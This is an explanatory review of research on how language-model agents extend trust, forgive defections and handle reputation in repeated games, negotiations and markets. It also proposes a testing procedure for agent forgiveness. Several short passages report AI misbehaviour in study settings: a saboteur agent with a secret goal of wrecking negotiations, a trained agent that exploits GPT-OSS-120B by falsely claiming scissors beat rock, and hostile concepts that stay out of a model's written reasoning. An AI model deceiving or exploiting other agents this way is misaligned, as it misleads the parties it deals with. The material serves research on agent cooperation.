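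Zhu and colleagues also built a small market with six sellers and six buyers. High quality cost sellers more to produce, and buyers could order a customized product, order a cheaper standard one or refuse to buy. When buyers could publish reviews, sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning model offered high quality 99% of the time, up from 11% without reviews, and buyers ordered customized products 95% of the time, up from 8%. With Kimi K2, sellers also offered high quality 99% of the time, but buyers ordered customized products only 38% of the time. A high-quality seller earned 2 points from a customized sale and nothing from a standard one, so many of Kimi's sellers earned little from offering high quality.

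### When agents know whom to trust but don't act on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, by Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), examines this gap between having a good record and benefiting from it. In its system, TASMAN, five language-model agents negotiate over a project, including details such as its budget and location. A deal needs four of the five votes, and each agent has a private minimum it should accept. One agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The same five agents hold 20 different negotiations of at most 15 rounds each. They don't keep transcripts of earlier negotiations, so only their trust scores carry over.

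One of the three scoring methods adapts the beta reputation score. After each negotiation, an agent counts the good and bad acts it noticed from each other agent, and a program then updates the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the other two methods, the model itself rates each partner, using either a fixed rubric or criteria it chooses.

The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In groups where two of the honest agents bargained hard, the saboteur had the lowest beta score in 90% to 95% of assessments. Honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that every agent starts with, because the others recorded few bad acts against it. An agent judging by the score alone could therefore hardly tell a known saboteur from a newcomer, and the saboteur would gain little by taking a new identity.

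The next table shows how often negotiations ended in a deal. In the "scores only" condition, agents saw their scores and a general definition of trust. With guidance, they also read instructions for interpreting the scores and using them in proposals and votes. In the last column, agents had the guidance, but their scores were random numbers.

| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Beta scores only | Beta scores with guidance | Random scores with guidance |
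|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini, two** | 47.0% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| **Gemini, one** | 36.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 33.5% |
| **Grok, two** | 41.5% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| **Grok, one** | 45.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate with any of the three methods. Guidance helped Grok a great deal in groups with one hard bargainer. To test whether guided agents did better because they formed better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. Agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so nearly all the improvement came from how the agents used the scores.

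Every negotiation included a deal that met all four honest agents' minimum requirements, and they could pass it without the saboteur's vote. But if one of them held out for more, its vote and the saboteur's were enough to block the deal. Some honest agents correctly predicted that the saboteur would vote no, but wrongly concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did.

The saboteur never reformed, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent regains trust, but the updating rule allows a rough estimate. In the two methods where the model rates partners itself, an agent's new score is 70% of its old score plus 30% of its latest rating. When Gemini chose its own criteria, the saboteur ended near 0.2 and honest agents near 0.68. If the saboteur then earned ratings of 0.68, its score would pass 0.55, which the researchers count as high trust, after four negotiations.

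Recovery would probably take longer in practice. Agents saw their old scores when they rated a partner, which may have influenced the new rating. They also accepted fewer proposals from partners they distrusted, even when the proposal met their own minimum. Acceptance rates were 9 to 40 percentage points lower for low-trust proposers than for high-trust ones. Under the fixed rubric, a partner's rating depends partly on how often others accept its proposals, so distrust can lower the rating of an agent that has started making reasonable offers.

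An agent can also get a bad score without sabotaging anything. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on low-trust proposers concerned the saboteur, and most of the rest concerned honest agents that bargained hard.

### A seller's first bad rating

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu used the histories of eBay sellers to study how a first negative rating affects sales. Weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. If the decline continued at that rate, a seller would lose half their sales in a little over eight weeks.

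A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave the market, and they received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving.

These figures describe what followed a bad rating, but the rating may not have caused it. A seller whose service was already getting worse would have lost customers anyway. Later complaints may also have come faster because sellers made less effort once they lost their perfect records. If so, a reputation system that punishes a first offense too harshly could encourage a second. Complaints rose before sellers left, which suggests that some took advantage of their reputation because they would soon have no use for it.

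An experiment on the same site found a much smaller effect. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, had an established seller offer matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the established name. One or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay under the new names. Buyers may already have been so cautious about newcomers that they learned little from a bad rating, whereas an established seller has more to lose.

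Developers have begun to design similar records for AI agents. *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, a 2025 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a public registry where clients can rate the agents they have hired. A client can revoke its own rating, and anyone can attach a response, so an accused agent could add proof that it paid a refund. The draft sets no expiry date for ratings, and it contains no evidence on how these rules affect an agent's later business.

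If clients can revoke their complaints, an agent has a reason to compensate a client it has failed. However, a dishonest client can also post a false complaint and demand payment to remove it. If AI agents lose as much business from a first bad rating as eBay sellers seemed to, even an innocent agent might pay.

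## Training agents to forgive without being exploited

A developer can prompt an agent to forgive, but Pal and colleagues found that one sentence can make some models forgive everything and leave others unchanged. The alternative is to train the model to forgive, usually with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score better than expected. When two agents learn this way from their own payoffs, they usually learn to defect.

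### Why agents learn to defect

Suppose two agents start by cooperating or defecting at random. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Cooperating also doesn't make the partner more likely to cooperate next, because the partner's next move is random too. Both agents therefore shift toward defection. Cooperation earns more only when the partner reciprocates, which neither agent does at the start.

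In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of agents that each ignored the other's learning. In their game, mutual cooperation scored −1 a round and mutual defection −2. After training, the pairs averaged −1.98.

Language models start out more cooperative, but Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that this doesn't last. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three ten-round games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs and moves labeled A and B. In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to each agent. Both say how much they want, and if their requests add up to more than there is, each gets a proportional share. Trust-and-Split works the same way with ten coins, but each agent must ask the other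 which of them values the coins more.

In all three games, every model ended up playing greedily. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about how much they valued the coins but then claimed all of them.

One remedy is to reward each agent for the pair's total payoff. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator raises the total from 5 to 6, and cooperating with a defector raises it from 2 to 5. An agent trained on the total therefore has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, and no reason to retaliate.

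Piche and colleagues' results in Trust-and-Split show that agents trained to maximize the players' combined payoff can be exploited. Two such agents averaged 49.9 points each, out of a possible 50. When one was paired with an agent trained on its own payoff, it averaged 17.5 while its partner averaged 50.6.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). An ordinary learner treats its partner's behavior as fixed, whereas a LOLA agent predicts how the partner will change after its next learning step and adjusts its own behavior to influence that change. An ordinary agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected total points given both agents' parameters, while a LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted learning step. Retaliation can then be worthwhile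 even when it loses points now, because it teaches the partner to defect less. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the same game, and most learned something like tit-for-tat (TFT). But LOLA requires the partner's parameters or an estimate of them based on its moves, and using estimates made cooperation less reliable. *COLA* (2022) criticizes LOLA's assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. For language models, the main obstacle is computation, which grows with the square of the number of parameters.

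### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper method. It uses each agent's advantage, which is how much better its results from a given round onward are than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights the agent's move in round t by its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment changes that weight to

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

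A positive weight makes the move more likely in the same situation, and a negative weight less likely. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round. The sum in brackets covers the agent's own earlier advantages, and the discount factor γ gives recent rounds more influence. The constant β scales the whole added term.

The added term depends on two signs:

| Agent's recent results | Move that helps the partner | Move that hurts the partner |
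|---|---|---|
| **Better than expected** | more likely | less likely |
| **Worse than expected** | less likely | more likely |

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. The partner has just defected unexpectedly, giving the agent an advantage of −3, and earlier rounds went as expected, so the sum in brackets is −2.7. If the agent now forgives and the partner's advantage is +3, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (−2.7), or about −3.6. If it retaliates and the partner's advantage is −3, the term is about +3.6. Training therefore favors retaliation, unless forgiving improves the agent's own later results enough to outweigh this difference.

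If the partner accepts the retaliation, the agent does better than expected. If the advantage in that round is +2, the sum rises to about −0.6, and the term discourages cooperation roughly three quarters less. A contrite partner can therefore win cooperation back quickly. A long good record helps much less, because the advantage is about zero when the agent already expected the partner to cooperate.

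Duque and colleagues trained small neural networks this way, and the networks learned to play much like TFT. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of the method's success to a strong initial bias toward cooperation, which keeps agents from settling into defection early in training. The bias matters because the added term is zero once both agents are at a Nash equilibrium, as Duque and colleagues also proved. Mutual constant defection is such an equilibrium, so the term can't move a pair of agents out of it.

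### Language models trained with Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it eight times on each game, using a different random seed each time. The model played against an earlier version of itself in about half of its training matches, so that it wouldn't adapt only to its current behavior.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators. Against a constant defector, they cooperated in the first round and then defected. Over ten rounds, that gives the agent an average of 0.9 points a round and the defector 1.4.

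The table shows average points per round in the other two games. Where the agents differ, the first figure is for the agent named first.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment and defector** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
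| **Two defectors** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| **Cooperator and defector** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Agents trained with this method lost very little to defectors, but they exploited partners that always cooperated.

The averages include failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in constant defection. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 points, close to the maximum of 50. When the method was tried on another model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed answers.

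The strength of the added term, β, needs careful tuning. With β at zero, every run ended in greedy play. When β was too large, agents could increase the term by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

As a harder test, Piche and colleagues checked whether another agent could learn to exploit the finished one. They froze the trained agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split. The new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it. For example, it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled it to the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano in a single run.

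### What noise in training would change

Piche and colleagues did not test recovery from a single accidental defection, and their games had no execution errors. Their only evidence on recovery comes from sample games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the trained agent retaliated once after its partner defected, then cooperated again when the partner did. In a game of Split No-Comm, it retaliated for two rounds. In both games, though, the partner had already gone back to cooperating. A copy of the agent that played strict tit-for-tat would retaliate in turn, and the feud could last for the rest of the game.

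Agents trained without errors have little reason to learn forgiveness. Two agents with the same strategy average 3 points a round whether they play tit-for-tat (TFT), generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) or grim trigger, because neither defects. With errors on 5% of moves, two TFT agents would average about 2.74 points a round over ten rounds, while two GTFT agents that forgive a defection with probability q = 1/3 would average 2.88. Agents would therefore score higher by forgiving when errors occur, but the difference is small enough that training might need many games to detect it.

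Training with noise alone doesn't teach an agent when to stop forgiving, because two copies of the agent score best under noise if they forgive everything. The training games must also include partners that exploit forgiveness, such as one that defects every second round.

Too much noise could destroy cooperation. The Advantage Alignment term depends on results, not intentions, so it penalizes helping a partner after an accidental defection just as it does after a deliberate one. Cooperation between Mahadew and Shock's intention-inferring agents collapsed at 15% noise, but it did not collapse when they played with a TFT partner, even at 25%. A developer could therefore start with an error rate of a few percent and include partners with fixed strategies, such as TFT, in the training games.

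### Steering a model toward forgiveness

Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They collected forgiving and unforgiving answers to the same questions, recorded the model's average internal activity for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They treated the difference as a direction associated with forgiveness and added a multiple of it to the model's activity as it decided what to do in eight short scenarios.

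GPT-4.1 mini judged the steered answers more forgiving in every game. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, a punishment game and a game about choosing a partner. In the trust game, the model has $100 and can send any part of it to a partner that kept everything last time. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a small, careful transfer of around $30. Without steering, the model more often sympathized with the partner's difficulties or pointed out how much it could gain by investing.

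This can happen because Sun and Zhang derived the direction from written answers, not from moves in games. People who write about giving second chances often recommend rebuilding trust slowly, and an agent that follows this advice sends less money. The judge rated how forgiving the answer sounded, so it gave higher scores to forgiving language even when the agent sent less.

A less forgiving choice isn't always a worse one. In the partner-choice game, one candidate had returned a fair share in eight of ten earlier games and the other in two, so choosing the first was sensible. Unforgiving choices are harder to explain this way in the punishment game, where the model could pay $5 to make a partner that had taken too much lose $15.

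Steering can change a model's choices as well as its words. When Sun and Zhang steered the same model toward altruism, the amount it gave away in a simple sharing game rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. They tested only one model, and GPT-4.1 mini, which rated the answers, had also helped select the ones that defined each direction. The ratings may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1 mini classifies forgiveness.

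In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of either self-interested or moral choices. This changed its behavior substantially, but both versions sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

### Rewarding moral behavior

A developer can also add a moral rule to the reward. *MoralReason* (2025) describes work by Tennant and colleagues, who trained a language model with rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges them by whether they follow a rule.

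The choice of reward affects whether an agent learns to forgive. A utilitarian reward equal to the pair's total payoff favors cooperating with a constant defector, which is the weakness described earlier. A rule-based reward might instead deduct points for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. With the standard payoffs, a deduction of more than 2 points would remove the gain from a first defection. But that rule doesn't cover what to do after the partner defects, so it doesn't teach forgiveness.

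A flat bonus for each act of forgiveness is unlikely to bring q, the probability of forgiving a defection, close to the safe limit of one third. Against a fixed set of partners, the bonus is either large enough to make forgiving worthwhile every time or too small to matter, so it tends to push q toward 1 or 0.

Tennant and colleagues' model applied its training to other games, but *MoralReason* argues that these were too similar to the training game to prove much about general behavior. In a stronger test, *Pedagogical Games* reports that training only on numerical games with moral rewards reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This worked when the training used repeated public goods games, but not when it used two-player reciprocity games. Forgiving a partner is easiest to define and train in two-player games, so training agents to forgive this way may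 not carry over to other settings.

### Learning through a reputation

Ordinary reinforcement learning is also harder when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. The reward for helping a stranger comes many rounds later, through the agent's reputation, and by then the agent can't easily tell which act earned it.

The method that Lin and colleagues call the reciprocity gradient calculates this connection step by step. The agent first watches the others and builds a model of how they rate acts and respond to reputations. It then uses the chain rule from calculus. In the simplest case, with one later encounter, helping slightly more changes the agent's payoff by

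b × (change in rating per unit of help) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in help received per unit of reputation) − c,

where b and c are the benefit and cost of helping, as before. For example, if b is 3, c is 1 and the three changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so helping pays. The full method adds up the effects over all later encounters, including those that pass through other agents' reputations. It also trains the ratings that the agent gives to others.

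Lin and colleagues tested the method with small neural networks, not language models. In the main test, the agent had two partners. One always defected, and the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The agent learned when to help and how to rate others, and earned 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation. Four standard or reputation-based learning methods learned to respond the same way regardless of reputation. When no pair could meet twice, the new method's payoff fell to 79%, and the agent began giving everyone the same rating.

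The method finds the most profitable behavior in a given population, which isn't always honest cooperation. In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to exploit partners in good standing for the 5-point temptation payoff. Some tests started agents with random reputations, so a learner could begin with a bad record. But the learner's average payoff doesn't show how quickly it would repair that record.

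### Words, familiar partners and new ones

These methods change different things, and a good result for one says little about the others.

| Method | What changed | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering toward forgiveness** | wording, with some choices moving the opposite way | short written scenarios |
| **Rewarding the pair's total** | choices with familiar partners | copies, and defectors that exploited it |
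| **Advantage Alignment** | choices with familiar and some new partners | copies, cooperators, defectors and an agent trained against it |
| **Moral rewards** | choices in some new settings | similar games and unrelated environments |
| **Reciprocity gradient** | choices and ratings with familiar partners | the population the agent had learned from |

*The Memory Curse* fine-tuned a model on forward-looking explanations and tested it only against copies of itself, so this method also belongs with those that change choices among familiar partners.

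An agent trained for one population may do badly in another. For example, an agent that learns under stern judging to refuse to cooperate with agents with bad reputations will damage its own reputation in a market that uses image scoring. It will have to learn the new norm before it can recover.

Advantage Alignment has the best evidence of working with new partners, because an agent trained to beat it ended up cooperating. But Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, and the new partners were hand-written rules or versions of the same Qwen model. Their results don't show how the trained agent would treat a different developer's model after that model's first missed delivery.

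## Testing how an agent forgives

A developer who has trained an agent to forgive still needs to know what it will do when an unfamiliar partner defects. Its overall cooperation rate is a poor guide to this. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its moves, the highest rate among 25 models. But it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and only 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. The 4.5% is also hard to interpret because it includes defections by all partners, including programs that always defect. Refusing to cooperate with those programs is sensible and doesn't show how the model responds to a first defection.

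Different agents can also have the same cooperation rate. Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds with a partner that defects in round 1 and then always cooperates, and 20 rounds with a partner that always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in 19 rounds of the first game and 1 round of the second, or 50% overall. An agent that chooses at random also averages 50%. An agent that cooperates first and then does the opposite of TFT scores 55%, even though it mostly defects against the partner that reformed and always cooperates with the one that didn't.

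### A proposed procedure

The following procedure combines features of published experiments. It is a proposal, not an established test.

The agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs against a program. The two actions have neutral labels, and the prompt gives a 95% chance of another round. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) also uses a random ending to reduce last-round effects, which can be large. When the prompt gave the number of rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to round 9 and none in round 10.

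The tester varies three things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| **When the partner first defects** | round 1, or round 10 after nine cooperative rounds |
| **What the prompt says about errors** | nothing; that moves can misfire; that this defection was an accident; that it was deliberate |
| **What the partner does next** | makes amends and cooperates; defects every second round; always defects |

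The partner that makes amends should keep cooperating after the agent retaliates once, then defect in response to any further defection. If it cooperated whatever the agent did, as GPT-4's partner did in the experiment by Akata and colleagues, the agent would earn more by never forgiving it.

The error settings follow the experiment by Rand and colleagues, which also provides a human benchmark. When players could see that a partner's intended move differed from the actual one, their own next move matched the intended move in 82% of cases.

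A tester could add a condition in which the partner says its defection was an accident. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people announce their intended moves in a game with errors. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when those returns were low.

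Describing a history and asking for a single move, as Pal and colleagues did, would take less computation than playing out a whole game. Sun and Zhang wrote suitable histories, including one in which the partner defects after three cooperative rounds and another in which the partner has cooperated twice since defecting. Every model then faces the same situation, but one move can't show how long cooperation takes to return.

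### Four measures

The tester records how often the agent cooperates immediately after the first defection, how many rounds pass before both sides cooperate again, how many points the agent loses to a repeat offender, and how much more often it forgives accidents than deliberate defections. The table shows what some known rules would score. Recovery times are for the partner that makes amends. Losses are in points per round over a long game. In the fourth column they are relative to the 3 points each side earns from steady cooperation, and in the last column to the 1 point each earns from mutual defection.

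| Rule | Immediate forgiveness | Recovery time | Loss to a partner that defects every second round | Loss to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 0% | 2 rounds | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Grim trigger (GRIM)** | 0% | never | 0 | 0 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), q = 1/3** | 33% | 1.7 rounds | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T)** | 100% | 1 round | 1.50 | 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | 100% | 1 round | 1.50 | 1.00 |
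| **TFT that copies intentions** | 100% for accidents, 0% otherwise | 1 or 2 rounds | 0.50 | 0 |

No single column separates all six rules. TFT and GRIM differ in recovery time but not in immediate forgiveness, and TF2T differs from unconditional cooperation only against the constant defector. *M3-BENCH* (2026) lists forgiveness and retaliation as separate indicators, but if both describe the agent's next move, the two rates always add up to 100%.

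An average recovery time would make the agent look more forgiving than it is, because it would leave out games that ended before cooperation returned. It is safer to report the share of games in which cooperation returned within, say, five rounds, counting only games that lasted that long.

### How many games are enough

Suppose an agent forgives the first defection in 25 of 50 games. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points. The agent's true generosity could be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

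Fifty games are too few to distinguish a generosity of 1/3, the safe limit in a long game, from 1/2, which a partner can exploit. An agent with a true rate of 1/3 would usually score between 20% and 46%, which overlaps with the range for 1/2. If the true rate were 1/2, a standard test against the 1/3 limit would fail to detect the excess about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two agents with these rates, a tester needs about 140 games with each. The procedure has 24 combinations of settings, so a full test at that size would take about 3,400 games per agent.

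Low forgiveness rates need a different formula, the Wilson interval, which remains valid near 0% and 100%. If an agent never forgives in 50 games, the calculation above gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval puts the upper limit at about 7%. This difference matters because two GTFT agents that forgive 7% of defections end a feud after about 13 retaliations on average, while two that never forgive may continue it forever.

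### How much the prompt's format matters

More games don't help if the result depends on how the tester happened to write the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They gave each model a short persona describing a strategic player trying to maximize its long-term payoff, written as plain sentences, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied the description of the game and the format of the record of past rounds. They ran 30 games per condition.

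The table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation that each kind of change made when two copies of a model played each other.

| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Format of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 36.0 | 9.0 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) |
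| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its moves with the plain sentences and 97% with the table, but only 23% with the list. The table and the list used nearly the same phrases, so layout seems to matter for this model. The sentences and the list differed slightly in wording, which could explain part of the gap between them. Gemini cooperated about equally with the list and the table, so wording may explain the whole difference between its results with those formats and with the sentences.

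Ye and colleagues measured overall cooperation and payoffs, so their results don't show whether the format changed how often models defected first or how they responded to a defection. Either way, a tester should use several formats. Suppose an agent's generosity averages 50% across formats, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Playing 50 games in one format would estimate that average with a margin of error of about 41 points, and playing 1,000 would only reduce the margin to 39. Splitting the 50 games evenly across ten formats would reduce it to about 18.

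### Comparing an agent with the best response

The four measures describe what an agent does but not what it should have done. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) introduces a benchmark for judging the choices of agents that work with imperfect partners. Each of its 324 scenarios involves three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work or pay for a safeguard. The rules give every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. This reference policy chooses the action with the lowest total expected cost, which includes the cost now and the cost of everything that follows, assuming the best choices from then on.

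In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, one of type Y and then another of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter its ability at X. The agent can delegate the last job, where a failure would cost 12, or use a guaranteed backup for 3.50. If the first job succeeds, the last has a 73.5% chance of succeeding, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18 and is the better choice. If the first job fails, the expected cost of delegating rises to 5.88 and the backup is better. The result of job Y should not affect the decision.

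The benchmark also tests whether models give something up to get useless information. In 32 scenarios, the best first step was not to test either partner. In another 15, the best first choice was worse in the short term but revealed more about a partner.

| Model | Decisions correct | All three correct | Needless tests, out of 32 | Chose the more informative start, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
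| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect, so the tasks aren't too hard for current models. Some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's errors were answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Each model attempted each scenario only once.

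Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have improved any later decision. This makes it harder to measure trust by whether a model will give something up to check a partner's work, because the model may be checking out of habit rather than doubt.

Models often reacted to a failure in the right direction but too strongly. One pair of histories differed in whether a partner's work passed a quality check. The best response was to keep the basic contract after a pass and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after a pass and a more expensive guarantee after a failure. A test that measured only whether they became more cautious after a failure would have missed this error.

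Supplying exact probabilities didn't reliably fix such mistakes. When Chu and Huang did this in 24 scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight earlier errors but made five new ones.

Most of these partners fail because they lack ability, not because they gain by failing, but a forgiveness test could use the same method. The prompt could say that 90% of partners play TFT but misfire in 5% of moves, and that the rest always intend to defect but misfire just as often. Suppose the agent has cooperated so far and must choose between cooperating once more and defecting for good. Assuming no further misfires and a 95% chance of another round, the formula given earlier makes cooperating again worthwhile if the partner is at least 2.7% likely to be playing TFT. As in the earlier example, that probability is 32% after an opening defection and 2.4% after two in a row, so the agent should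 cooperate again after the first defection but not after the second.

### Reading the agent's view of its partner

An agent may fail to forgive because it misjudges its partner or because it responds badly to a correct judgment. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, tries to separate these causes in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of program. The researchers cut off its written reasoning after each sentence and asked it which kind of partner it faced and whether it would cooperate. They took its answers from the probabilities it assigned to each option.

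Reasoning helped against four of the five programs but not against tit-for-tat (TFT). The probability the model gave to cooperating with TFT, the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. In 95% of the TFT rounds where the model's reasoning ended with the wrong view of its partner, it had reached the right one earlier.

The model's own defections caused part of the problem. TFT copied them, and as mutual defections filled the ten rounds the model could see, TFT began to look like a constant defector. The average probability the model gave to TFT fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten.

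The model put the probability that its partner was playing TFT at 43% on average, which should have been enough to try cooperating. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. After mutual defection with TFT, an agent that keeps defecting can expect 3.3 points, while one that returns to cooperation can expect 7. If the partner always defects, one attempt to cooperate loses 1 point, so trying is worthwhile when the probability of TFT is above about 21%. But the average combines games where the model was fairly sure of TFT with games where it had almost ruled it out, and in the second group its defection was consistent with its mistaken belief.

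The researchers also looked for concepts in the model's internal activity. In 71% of rounds, words such as "punish" or "retaliate" were among the leading candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning. This is weak evidence of hidden hostility, because they were also common when the partner always cooperated.

A tester could use the first method to ask the agent, partway through its reasoning, whether the partner's last defection was an accident. If the agent says it was and then retaliates, better inference about the partner's intent won't help. The method requires access to the model's reasoning and output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

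### What these tests leave open

A model may recognize the test as a game. In the November study, the model's internal activity included words such as "strategy" and "some players", which the researchers take as a sign that it recognized an economic game. A tester can check for this by repeating the test as an ordinary work task with the same payoffs, such as one in which a price file fails to arrive, and seeing whether the agent forgives as often.

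An agent's results against scripted partners may not carry over to games against other models. When Ye and colleagues rewrote GPT-5.2's persona from plain sentences to a table, its cooperation rate changed by an average of 59 percentage points against four scripted programs but by only 1 point against a copy of itself. Rewriting the sentences as a list changed it by 27 points against the programs and 75 against the copy. A tester should therefore use scripted partners to compare agents under identical conditions, then pair each agent with copies of itself and with other developers' models.

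The stakes are also artificial, since a model loses nothing when its score falls. The 25-model study leaves open whether its results would hold in natural-language dealings that involve real money. Real tasks also offer more choices than cooperating or defecting. After a missed delivery, an agent can ask for a log, order a smaller batch or find another supplier, and its generosity in a two-move game may not predict which it chooses. A developer could record how deployed agents respond to real missed deliveries and compare the results with their test scores.
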